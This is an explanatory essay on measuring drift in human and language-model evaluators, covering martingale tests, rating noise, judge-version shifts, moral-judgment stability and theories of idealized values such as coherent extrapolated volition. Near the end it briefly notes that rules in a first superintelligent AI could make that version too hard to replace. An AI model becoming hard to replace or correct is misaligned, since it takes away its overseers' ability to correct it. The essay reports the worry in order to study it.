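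A developer with many records can average the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty, and check whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only if the total movement across the records is at least 3. The number of changes alone is a poor guide to whether there is enough data, because a thousand tiny changes can contain very little information.

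They applied this version to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20 percent greater than the fall in uncertainty. The excess was also fairly stable for each person. Among forecasters who gave more forecasts than average, the excess in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with the excess in the second half. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found a far larger gap in a national survey of Americans' wage expectations, with about five times as much movement as the fall in uncertainty could account for.

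Evaluators without any values can also fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin tested a baseball website whose algorithm estimates, play by play, how likely the home team is to win. Over 11,753 games, its estimates moved 7 percent too little. One possible reason is that the algorithm uses past games in a similar situation without accounting for how the present game reached that situation, so a new estimate can leave out information that the previous one included. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closer to the standard. They moved 4.6 percent too much, or 1.2 percent when the researchers left out very small trades.

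### Counting swings

A developer can also count how often the score falls to some low level and then climbs to a high one. With levels of 0.3 and 0.7, the woman's record has two such swings, from year 5 to year 6 and from year 9 to year 10. The climb from 0.35 to 0.8 doesn't count, because it starts above 0.3.

With these levels, the trader in the earlier argument earns at least 0.4 on each swing and can lose at most 0.3. By Doob's upcrossing bound, a martingale's expected number of swings is therefore at most 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, however long the record is.

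For this record, we can get a stronger result by bounding the probability of each move in the score separately. A martingale at 0.3 has at most a 3/7 chance of ever reaching 0.7, since a higher chance would put its expected future value above 0.3. By symmetry, a score at 0.7 has at most a 3/7 chance of falling to 0.3, and a score at 0.5 has at most a 5/7 chance. Starting from 0.5, two full swings require a fall to 0.3, a climb to 0.7, another fall and another climb, so their probability is at most 5/7 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 3/7, or about 5.6 percent.

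This is stronger evidence than the 17 percent from Markov's inequality, but only if the developer chose 0.3 and 0.7 before looking at the scores. If he looked first and then moved the lower level to 0.4, he would count four swings in the same record. Searching many records for the worst one would also mislead him, since among a thousand evaluators whose scores are martingales starting at 0.5, as many as 56 could be expected to make two swings.

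Counting swings is easy to explain to someone who doesn't know statistics, but it ignores some of the information in the record. An evaluator who alternates between 0.35 and 0.65 forever has no swings by this count, although anyone could predict her next score. Her movement grows by 0.09 a year, so the movement test would eventually flag her record.

### How careless ratings imitate drift

Real ratings contain noise, which we have ignored so far. The woman may give 0.7 one day and 0.6 the next without changing her opinion, and this noise makes a fixed opinion look like it is drifting.

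Researchers measure noise by test-retest reliability, the correlation between two sets of ratings of the same items made a short time apart. Suppose an evaluator has a fixed opinion of each of several hundred pieces of advice. Her opinions have a variance of 0.04 across the items, and each rating adds an independent error with a variance of 0.01. The reliability is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8.

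If we regress the change between her first and second ratings on the first, the opinions cancel out of the change and leave only the second error minus the first. The first error is also part of the first rating, so the slope is

b = −0.01/(0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2

In general the slope is the reliability minus one. An item rated 0.9 when the average is 0.5 probably had a positive error in its first rating, and its expected second rating is 0.82. A developer who didn't know about the noise would conclude that the evaluator's extreme opinions soften over time, even though none of them has changed.

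Noise also adds movement. Each change includes the errors in two ratings, so its square grows by twice the error variance on average. Over nine changes, an error variance of 0.01 adds 0.18 to the expected movement. This raises the most movement we should expect from the ten-year record from 0.25 to 0.43, and the probability limit from Markov's inequality from 17 to 28 percent.

The woman's record does not look like pure noise around a fixed opinion. For noise alone to produce an expected movement of 1.515 in nine changes, the errors would need a standard deviation of 0.29, about the same as for numbers picked at random from the whole scale. Her ten scores have a standard deviation of only 0.21, for which noise alone would produce a movement of about 0.8. Her movement is almost twice that because her high and low scores alternate so regularly. Noise alone would also give a regression slope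 of about −1 for a single item, or slightly less in a short record, and hers is −1.98.

The remedy is to collect two ratings each year, a few days apart, with enough other material in between that she doesn't remember her first answer. The developer then uses one rating to predict and the other as the starting point of the change:

(next year's rating) − (this year's second rating) = a + b·(this year's first rating) + error

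The two ratings from this year have separate errors, so noise no longer creates a slope. If her opinions really drift, noise in the predictor makes b too small, and the developer corrects this by dividing b by the reliability. Noise inflates the measure of movement too. It adds to each yearly squared change an amount equal to the average squared difference between the two ratings from the same year, so the developer subtracts that amount from each squared change. Averaging four ratings a year also shrinks the false slope from −0.2 to about −0.06.

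Repeated ratings remove only errors that differ between the two occasions. If the woman is in a bad mood for a week, both ratings will be low, and the developer will mistake the mood for her opinion. Augenblick and Rabin point out that large random changes in what a person actually believes may be better seen as a failure that a test should detect rather than remove as noise. They also calculate that for noise to explain the geopolitical forecasts, the errors at a probability of 0.5 would need a standard deviation of 0.13, which they consider implausibly large.

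### Drift in language models that act as evaluators

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models. Models are easier to test than people because a developer can ask a model the same question a thousand times, and the model has no access to its earlier answers unless the developer supplies them.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reports an early test in which models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 were given the results of 50 coin flips and continued the sequence. Flips that a model invents give no new information about the coin, so the share of heads it expects shouldn't change on average as it adds them. Most of the models passed over 25 invented flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they failed more often over 100. The paper calls such a failure an "introspective hallucination" because the model changes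 its prediction without any new outside information.

A later study looked at questions closer to those an evaluator faces. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on decisions to accept or reject academic papers. In the chain-of-thought condition, each model wrote out its reasoning step by step. A separate model, GPT-4o, then read the reasoning and gave a probability from 0 to 1 after each step. The researchers fitted

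Δb = β₀ + β₁·b_prior + ε

where b_prior is the probability before a step and Δb is the change that follows. The estimate of β₁ is the Martingale Score, which is the slope b from the regression above under another name.

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups, which combined six models, three kinds of question and three sets of instructions. This means the models' probabilities tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average slope was 0.103 on the Reddit opinions, 0.086 on academic papers and 0.037 on forecasts. With a slope of 0.103, two questions whose probabilities start 0.5 apart will be about 0.55 apart after one more step, and over 0.8 apart after five steps if the slope stays the same.

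Telling the models to be critical of their first opinion barely lowered the average slope across all setups, from 0.075 without any instruction to 0.072. Having two copies of a model debate the question worked better for forecasts, where none of the 18 slopes was statistically distinguishable from zero. DeepSeek R1 drifted least, and it was the only one of the six models that its developer had trained specifically to reason at length. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

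Noise in GPT-4o's ratings can't explain these results, since noise makes the slope negative, but knowledge of later steps could. Although He and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider only the steps up to the one it was rating, they gave it the whole chain of reasoning at once. Suppose an argument starts out neutral and is equally likely to end at 0.9 or 0.1. A judge who can't see the ending rates the first step at 0.5 either way, and the slope is zero. But one who has seen the ending might rate the first step at 0.6 when the argument ends at 0.9 and at 0.4 when it ends at 0.1. High first ratings would then rise and low ones would fall, as they did in the study. Showing GPT-4o one step at a time would reveal whether this explains the results.

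Some evidence suggests that the slopes reflect a real fault in the reasoning. On forecasting questions, setups with slopes further from zero also had less accurate final probabilities. Those with a slope near zero did slightly better than always guessing 50 percent, and those with a slope of 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues could not show the same relationship for academic papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. The Reddit opinions, where the drift was strongest, have no right answers to compare with.

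A model's judgments can stop drifting without becoming more accurate. Kim and colleagues found that a model's probabilities level off as it keeps answering the same question. Llama-3.1-8B got 78 percent of common-sense questions right when the researchers asked each one once, but 50 percent when they went by its answers over a long sequence, after the probabilities had leveled off. Starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently brought accuracy back to 78 percent.

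The model learns nothing about the question while it repeats itself, so a few bad early answers can lead to a steady run of bad answers, as in Pólya's urn. Kim and colleagues also trained models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. But they warn that this method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true. A developer who selected judges for low drift alone could choose one that is consistently wrong.

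### What passing and failing show

Passing a test means little if the test had little chance of detecting drift. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who overreact somewhat to every clue. The movement test detected them 10 percent of the time with 10 records and 62 percent with 100. It was almost useless for detecting people who interpret clues correctly but start with a probability of 0.6 when it should be 0.5. With 100 records, it detected them 6 percent of the time, while a simple check of whether the average change was zero detected them 52 percent of the time. A developer should run several tests and work out beforehand how much drift each could detect with the records available.

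Even with plenty of records, an evaluator who ignores all the evidence will pass the test, as will Pólya's urn and an evaluator whose standard changes in a direction no one can predict. Passing supports only the claim that today's score is the best available forecast of later scores.

If an evaluator fails the test after the developer has allowed for noise, part of the change in her judgments was predictable, and the developer may be able to use this to estimate where they will settle. For example, if her score moves half of the remaining distance to 0.8 each year, the regression predicts no further change at 0.8, so 0.8 is a better estimate of her final score than any score she has given so far. The woman's ten-year record offers no such estimate, because her scores keep jumping over the point where the formula predicts no change.

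A failed test doesn't show that the evaluator's values changed. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An evaluator with this habit can fail all three tests while applying the same standard every year.

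## How to separate new information from a change of values

A test for drift can show that a change in an evaluator's judgment was predictable, but not whether she learned something or came to care about different things. To find out, a developer can ask her to judge old cases again with the facts unchanged.

### Splitting a change into parts

Let J(s, f) be the score that an evaluator with standard s and information f would give if she made no careless errors. Her actual scores in year 1 and year 6 are J(s₁, f₁) + e₁ and J(s₆, f₆) + e₆, where e₁ and e₆ are her errors. The change from one to the other is the sum of three parts:

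- noise: e₆ − e₁
- the change of standard: J(s₆, f₁) − J(s₁, f₁)
- new facts: J(s₆, f₆) − J(s₆, f₁)

The term J(s₆, f₁), the score she would give the old facts by her new standard, cancels out of the sum. An ordinary record doesn't contain this score, because by year 6 she knows how her move turned out. She can't forget her five years on the coast and judge her own move afresh, but she can judge other people's moves without knowing how they turned out.

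The developer therefore writes a set of short cases in year 1 about strangers who received similar advice. She scores them that year and again in year 6, with the same text and no news of how the strangers fared. He uses the change in these scores to estimate how much her standard has changed. To measure noise, he collects a second rating of everything a few days after the first, as in the test for drift. After allowing for noise and the change of standard, he takes the remaining change in her score for the advice she received as his estimate of the effect of new facts.

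Suppose a hundred people moved to the same quiet town on an assistant's advice. Accurate ratings for the town would be 0.9 for quiet and 0.3 for career prospects, and in year 1 the residents weight the two equally. Their average score for the advice is 0.60 in year 1 and 0.78 in year 6.

When residents rate the advice twice within a few days, the average squared difference between the two ratings is 0.02. Half of this, 0.01, is the error variance of a single rating. The error in one resident's change in score from year 1 to year 6 therefore has a standard deviation of 0.14, so noise alone would produce a change of 0.18 or more, up or down, about one time in five. For the average change across a hundred residents, the standard deviation is only 0.014, so noise explains little of the rise.

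The residents also scored twenty old cases of strangers who moved to places like theirs. The average score for these cases rises by 0.12, which the developer attributes to a changed standard. That leaves 0.06 for new facts, give or take 0.03. These numbers would result if the weight on quiet had risen from 0.5 to 0.7, and if news that the railway will stay open had raised the town's career prospects from 0.3 to 0.5:

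| | Facts of year 1 | Facts of year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of year 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Standard of year 6 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The old cases have to resemble the advice. The score for a move to a lively city that deserves 0.3 for quiet and 0.9 for career prospects would have fallen by 0.12, and an even mixture of the two kinds of case would have shown no average change. A few lively-city cases are still useful as a check, because their scores would have risen too if the residents had merely become more generous with high numbers.

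The size of each part depends on the order of subtraction. The news about the railway was worth 0.10 by the standard of year 1 but only 0.06 by the standard of year 6, because the residents cared less about careers by then. The developer could estimate the missing 0.70 by showing the facts of year 6 to newcomers who score the old cases as the residents did in year 1.

### Where the split fails

An evaluator's beliefs about the facts can change even when the written cases stay the same. A resident who has seen her street flood may rate every seaside town in the old cases lower, and the developer would mistake what she learned about the sea for a change in her values. He can reduce this error by stating the flood risk in every case from the start.

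A harder problem arises when learning a fact also changes what someone cares about. Suppose a resident learns that her mother is seriously ill. The news counts against living far away, and it may also make family matter more to her, so that she scores strangers' moves differently. A comparison using the old cases would classify this second effect as a changed standard, even though learning a fact caused it. A developer who then removed the effect of the changed standard from her score would also remove part of her response to the news.

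He could have asked her in year 1 how she would weigh family and career if a parent fell ill. If she had given the weights she uses now, her standard would already have covered this case, and the whole change would be due to new facts. Otherwise, her standard would have changed. But people can't answer such questions about every event in advance, and many would be guessing.

People also revise their standards without learning any facts about the case. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about who should receive a kidney. Two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another began to treat the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant as a sign of the patient's quality of life. That participant may have valued quality of life all along and only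 just noticed its connection with work. The split between new information and changed values would still record a changed standard, because the description of the patients stayed the same.

### How stable human judgments are

Many people judge the same case differently a week later. For *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five lives. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names for the second session so people would be less likely to remember the stories.

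The correlation between the two ratings was 0.66, with a 95 percent interval from 0.58 to 0.72. On average, 49 percent of ratings changed, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint of the scale, from favoring the act to opposing it or the reverse. The rate of reversal ranged from 8 percent (interval 5 to 11) for a dilemma about a transplant to 20 percent (interval 16 to 26) for one about gas. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgments.

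Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong then checked whether people had changed their minds for a reason, in which case the new judgments should have lasted. But when 241 participants answered a third time, those who had changed a rating before had about three times the odds of changing it again. Only 16 percent said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and they accounted for about 17 percent of the earlier changes. Some of this instability may not be noise, since someone who is still working out her view might also change it twice. Still, a developer would have little reason to think the second week's ratings were better training data than the first week's.

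Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated the same questions more often in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, which analyzed responses from 52 people, every session included six particular pairs of patients twice, among many others. People made their own most frequent choice at least 99 percent of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time (with a margin of error of about 4 points) on the three divisive pairs. Someone choosing at random would score about 59 percent over twenty presentations of a pair, because they would usually pick one patient more often by chance.

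People wavered most when their other choices suggested that they rated two patients' claims about equally. Someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick a different one each day without changing their standards. Unfortunately for a developer, these close choices also reveal the most about how someone weighs one consideration against another.

To test whether people's standards changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each session's choices and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. Predictions from different sessions of the same person matched on 79.6 percent of pairs on average, compared with 88.6 percent for models fitted to the answers of an unvarying rule. The researchers take the gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the rule never made a mistake, and a person with a fixed standard who made occasional errors would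 also fall short of 88.6 percent, so the gap includes the effect of such errors as well as any change of standard. A better comparison would add errors to the rule's answers at the rate people contradict themselves within one session.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, offers somewhat better evidence of changing standards. It covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The models fitted to a person's sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Independent errors should cause as much disagreement after two days as after ten, so this decline suggests that something besides noise was building up. However, the correlation between agreement and time apart was weak, at −0.12.

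Keswani and colleagues also sorted people by whether their answers to repeated pairs and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. Fifty-five people had unstable answers but stable models, as one would expect from noise around a fixed standard. Another 49 had stable answers but unstable models, as one would expect if their weights had changed without affecting the repeated pairs. Most people were either stable on both measures (147) or unstable on both (153). Models trained on individuals' choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both than for those who were stable on both.

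Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

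Researchers rarely check whether the people who label data for AI agree with themselves. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported such a check. Recent checks give mixed results:

- In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the strong ones.
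- One person rated images again after six months for *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). Agreement was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and most differences were of a single step.
- *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high stability when people compared the same pairs of responses again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed.
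- *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in a public dataset where someone had scored an identical response 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched for large gaps, so the number says nothing about how common they are.

None of these studies covers several years, and people's values may change more over that time than over two weeks.

### Criteria that change during grading

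Judging can also change an evaluator's standard within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The practitioners gave the model's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and chose criteria for the checks to enforce. As they graded, they added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

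Regrading old cases helps to distinguish new information from a change of values. If the practitioners regraded the first answers they saw, those who had relaxed the rule about proper nouns would now pass some answers they had previously failed. Someone who had only added a criterion for a fault absent from those answers would give the same grades as before, so her old grades would still be usable even though the new criterion fills a gap in her standard.

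One practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Consistent grades can therefore hide a changed standard, which is a reason to keep evaluators from seeing their old scores.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time. The practitioners adapted their criteria to the answers in front of them, so a new model that answers differently could set off further changes. The sessions lasted about an hour, too short to test this. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes in experts, lay users and language models, and raises the question of how far the changes are genuine and how far they are reactions to the particular outputs. A developer could check by giving two groups of evaluators different outputs to grade and then the same set of old cases. If the groups grade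 the old cases differently, their standards depend on which outputs they saw.

### When a newer model replaces the grader

Developers who use a language model as a judge often replace it with its next version and keep the same instructions. The scores have the same format as before, but they now come from a different evaluator.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge of a fixed set of proposals. Of the proposals in the old judge's top 30 percent, 59 percent were not in the new judge's top 30 percent. Choosing the new top 30 percent at random would have dropped 70 percent of them. The new judge gave the same score to 93 percent of the proposals, so it could hardly rank them.

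Newer judges aren't consistently stricter or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of successive model versions as essay graders. How harshly the models graded changed in all five pairs, as the researchers had predicted. Agreement with the reference scores also clearly changed in four pairs, though the researchers had expected it to stay about the same. It rose when Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, and fell by more when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. Companies host these models, so changes in the surrounding software may have contributed.

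A developer who tracks only the average score could mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system being evaluated. *Who Drifted* (2026) studied this problem by keeping the same judge and the same answers but telling the judge to penalize every error and to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure between two. Rescoring a stored set of answers reveals such a change, just as rescoring old cases does with human evaluators.

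New information is easier to separate from a change of values when the evaluator is a model. The developer can measure noise by running the judge many times on the same text, and can run the old and new versions side by side if the old one is still available. The newer model may have more information than its predecessor, so a difference in scores could still come from facts. To test for this, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* gives both versions only the scoring rules in some trials, adds the same fixed facts in others, and provides a brief statement of a proposal's known defect in a third set. If the scores differ with the rules alone but match once both versions have the same facts, the difference probably came from information. If the scores still differ, the developer should treat them as two separate records.

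### When a foreseen judgment deserves deference

If the woman on the coast could foresee today the score she will give in year 6, she might wonder whether to adopt it now. Philosophers have discussed this question mainly for beliefs. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

Under Reflection, a person's probability for A, given that she will later assign A the probability r, should be r. Her present probability should therefore equal her expected later one. Reflection thus makes the martingale property a rule that a person's beliefs ought to follow.

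The main argument for the rule is that someone who breaks it can lose money for certain. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5 before a coin toss. She knows that she will be certain of heads if the coin lands heads but will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails, so her expected later probability is 0.75. A bookmaker pays her 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands heads. If it does, he sells the ticket back to her the next day for a dollar. If it lands tails, she still values such tickets at 50 cents, so he sells her that one and another like it at that price, though both are worthless. He gains 50 cents either way, and she could have worked this out beforehand.

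Zollman and Dorst show that this kind of argument succeeds against a person who always knows her own probabilities. If she is unsure of them, the result depends partly on whether she knows that she reliably acts on them. If she knows this, she can infer from her own prices how the coin landed and correct her probabilities.

In some cases, a person should clearly break the rule. David Christensen (1991) imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who knows that by tonight she will have taken it and be 99 percent sure she can fly shouldn't be 99 percent sure now. Forgetting is a less dramatic example. The woman remembers that it rained on the day she moved. In ten years she may have forgotten. If it rains in the town on one day in three, she will then think the probability that it rained that day is one third, but that gives her no reason to doubt her memory today.

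In *Distorted Reflection* (2009), R. A. Briggs showed that the principle holds for someone who is certain of her present probabilities and certain that she will update them correctly on true evidence. Briggs argued that when these conditions aren't met, a sure loss may reflect reasonable doubt about one's future self rather than incoherence. The drug and the failing memory both violate the second condition. So a developer should defer to a later judgment only to the extent that the evaluator will reach it by gaining true information, without losing or distorting the information she already has.

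Even a perfectly clear-headed evaluator can change her values, and Reflection doesn't cover that. A later belief about the railway can be more accurate than an earlier one because both are about the same railway. But when she raises the weight she gives quiet from 0.5 to 0.7, she isn't correcting a mistake about the town. In the example of the hundred residents, anyone who wants to know how good the advice was by the standard of year 1 should use the score of 0.70, which applies that standard to the facts of year 6. The extra 0.08 in the later score of 0.78 comes only from caring more about quiet.

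Someone who believes there are facts about what is worth caring about would reject a sharp division between new information and a change of values. On this view, living by the sea could teach a person that quiet matters more than she had thought, and her later standard would be evidence of how much it really matters. She would still need some reason to think the experience had improved her judgment, because five years in a demanding job in the capital might have led her to value quiet less, and that could also have felt like learning.

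### Experiences that change values unpredictably

So far the woman has been able to foresee how her standard will change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that this is impossible for some important choices. For instance, a person can't know what it is like to have a first child until she has one, and the experience may also change what she wants. She therefore doesn't know enough to decide by imagining how much she would value each outcome.

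Paul argues that asking people who have had the experience doesn't solve this problem. She imagines a person who can choose to become a vampire, and whose friends have all done so and recommend it. The friends may be telling the truth about how much they enjoy it, but they judge by the tastes of vampires. High scores from people who followed an assistant's advice to change their lives raise the same doubt. Paul suggests that a person can still rationally choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become.

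Richard Pettigrew replies that a rational choice doesn't require knowing what an outcome will be like. A person can treat her future values as uncertain and use evidence about people like her to assign probabilities to them. Suppose the woman is still in the capital and values life in the town at 0.3. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that living there would lead her to value it at 0.9, and a 40 percent chance that she would come to value it at 0.2. Her expected later value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

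She then has to decide how much her later values should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person combine the values of her past, present and future selves in a weighted average. If the woman gives her later self a weight of w and her present self the rest, the town is worth 0.3(1 − w) + 0.62w. If life in the capital is worth 0.5 to both selves, the town is the better choice only if w is greater than 0.625.

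A developer who trains on the evaluator's later score has set w to 1, perhaps without noticing. Pettigrew's method makes this choice explicit, but it requires both a forecast of her scores and the assumption that a 0.9 from her later self expresses as much value as a 0.9 from her present self. The developer can't establish that assumption from her ratings alone.

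## Whether an idealized judgment has one definite answer

The woman's score in year five depends partly on her neighbors, her memory and the assistant she still talks to. A developer who wants to exclude these influences can aim at her idealized judgment, which is the score she would give if she had all the facts, reasoned well and took as long as she needed.

An idealized judgment can fail as a target in two ways. It has no unique endpoint if the description of the better conditions fits several different scores, or none. Its endpoint lacks authority if the description fits exactly one score but the woman has no reason to accept that score. An argument can establish one failure without the other, and a reply to one may not help with the other.

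### Ideal advisers

People often want things that won't benefit them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. People also fail to want things they would enjoy, such as a fruit they have never tasted. Ideal-adviser theories therefore rely on the desires a person would have if she were better informed, rather than her present ones.

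Roderick Firth's 1952 theory holds that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every nonmoral fact, imagines each one vividly, has no personal stake or particular attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. The theory gives everyone the same answer only if all such observers would react alike.

Peter Railton's 1986 theory is about what is good for a particular person. He imagines her with full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, and asks what this informed self would want her actual self to want. The two selves may need different things. For example, her informed self already knows how often her town floods and has no use for a flood map, but would want her actual self to read one.

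Many defenders of such theories believe that informed desires make something good for a person, and are not just evidence that it is good. If the idealized judgment defines the right answer in this way, a developer has no independent fact to use in checking how often different procedures get it right, so the definition has to settle every detail.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal of this kind for a superintelligent AI. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to take box A because he thinks the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is to have box B. To work out someone's volition, an AI needs a procedure, or "dynamic", that starts from the person's present mind and adds what the AI knows.

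For humanity as a whole, the procedure extrapolates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI then acts where these wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong and clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and confused wish of 60 percent.

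Yudkowsky has three terms for what can go wrong:

- *Spread* means that the extrapolation is random or unpredictable. The woman's volition has spread if she would end up scoring the advice at 0.9 in some extrapolations and 0.3 in others.
- *Muddle* means that her wishes contradict each other. She might want company whenever she has quiet, and quiet whenever she has company.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to her present self. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

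Spread and muddle make it harder for an extrapolation to reach a unique endpoint. Distance mostly threatens the endpoint's authority, since an extrapolation could lead to the same clear wish every time and that wish could still be so distant that the woman would see nothing of herself in it.

If there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. He also wants distance to weaken a recommendation more than a warning. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. Later in the same essay, he became less sure that the first version of the procedure should include such rules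 about influence, because they could make that version too hard to replace.

### What the definition has to specify

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has the goal of making paperclips written in one part of its program. Its designers could add knowledge and intelligence while leaving the goal alone. People have no separate place where their values are stored, so a change that makes someone better informed may also change what she cares about. A definition therefore has to specify at least five things:

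- The starting person. The woman who received the advice in the capital and the same woman after five years on the coast have different standards, and the procedure may take them to different endpoints.
- The information and its order. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn him into an egoist. A definition that calls for full information has to say whether he reads it, and what he reads first.
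- The permitted changes to her mind. No human brain can hold all the facts, so hers would have to grow. Someone also has to decide whether the procedure makes her calmer or more empathetic, or removes desires that she dislikes.
- The stopping point. If ten copies of her think for a thousand years, they might still overlook something that a hundred copies would notice in a million.
- The judge of the procedure. This could be her present self, her improved self or the programmers. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

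Changing just one of these settings can reverse the verdict. Suppose the woman is still deciding whether to leave the capital and already has all the facts. As before, the town deserves 0.9 for quiet and 0.3 for career prospects, and the capital deserves 0.3 for quiet and 0.9 for career prospects. She gives a weight of 0.4 to quiet, 0.3 to interesting work and 0.3 to impressing her old classmates, but she wishes she didn't care what her classmates think. Good career prospects serve the last two aims.

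One definition gives her full information and keeps every desire that survives it, which we can suppose includes her desire to impress her classmates. A second definition also makes her more like the person she wishes she were, as Yudkowsky proposes, so it removes that desire. Her remaining weights, scaled up to add to 1, are 4/7 for quiet and 3/7 for work.

| | Town | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every desire that survives full information | 0.54 | 0.66 |
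| Also remove desires she wishes she didn't have | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The first definition favors staying and the second favors moving. More information can't decide between them, because both already assume she has all of it. Carlsmith asks why a desire about one's desires, such as her wish to be a better person, should overrule the others. The second definition's answer also depends on when she stops deliberating. If another year of thought convinces her that caring about her classmates' opinion is harmless, she will no longer wish to stop caring, and the second definition will also favor staying in the capital.

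### Whether one adviser can compare every life

A full-information theory requires an adviser who knows what every possible life would be like for the person living it. Sobel argued in 1994 that it is hard to see how anyone could know this. Descriptions may not be enough, since understanding them can require experiences the adviser lacks. But having all the experiences creates a new problem. In Sobel's example, an adviser who has had many first kisses can no longer learn what another would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone.

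Comparing a life in the town with a life in the capital raises the same difficulty. For someone who has never left the town, not knowing any other life is part of what living there is like, and an adviser who remembers the capital can't share that experience. Sobel also considered erasing the adviser's memory before each life and restoring all her memories at the end, so that she could experience each life without remembering the others. But the shock of remembering them all at once might distort her judgment when she compared them.

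If this argument succeeds, the definition describes an evaluator who can't exist, so it has no endpoint. This leaves open whether her verdict would have authority if she did exist. The argument is weaker for narrower judgments, because an adviser can learn whether the railway will close without losing her ability to imagine life near the station.

Sobel's 2009 article defends idealization against a different objection, from David Enoch. Enoch points out that it makes sense to change a watch's battery because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery couldn't make it wrong. Similarly, he argues, someone who thinks desires determine what is good has no obvious reason to improve those desires, except to avoid implausible results.

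Sobel answers with the example of an ice cream tasting. The organizers vary the order of the flavors and have tasters cleanse their palates between samples. They don't need an opinion about which flavor a taster should like best, because their aim is for her to learn what each one is really like. According to Sobel, full information is likewise meant to let a person's desires respond to an option as it is, not as she mistakenly imagines it.

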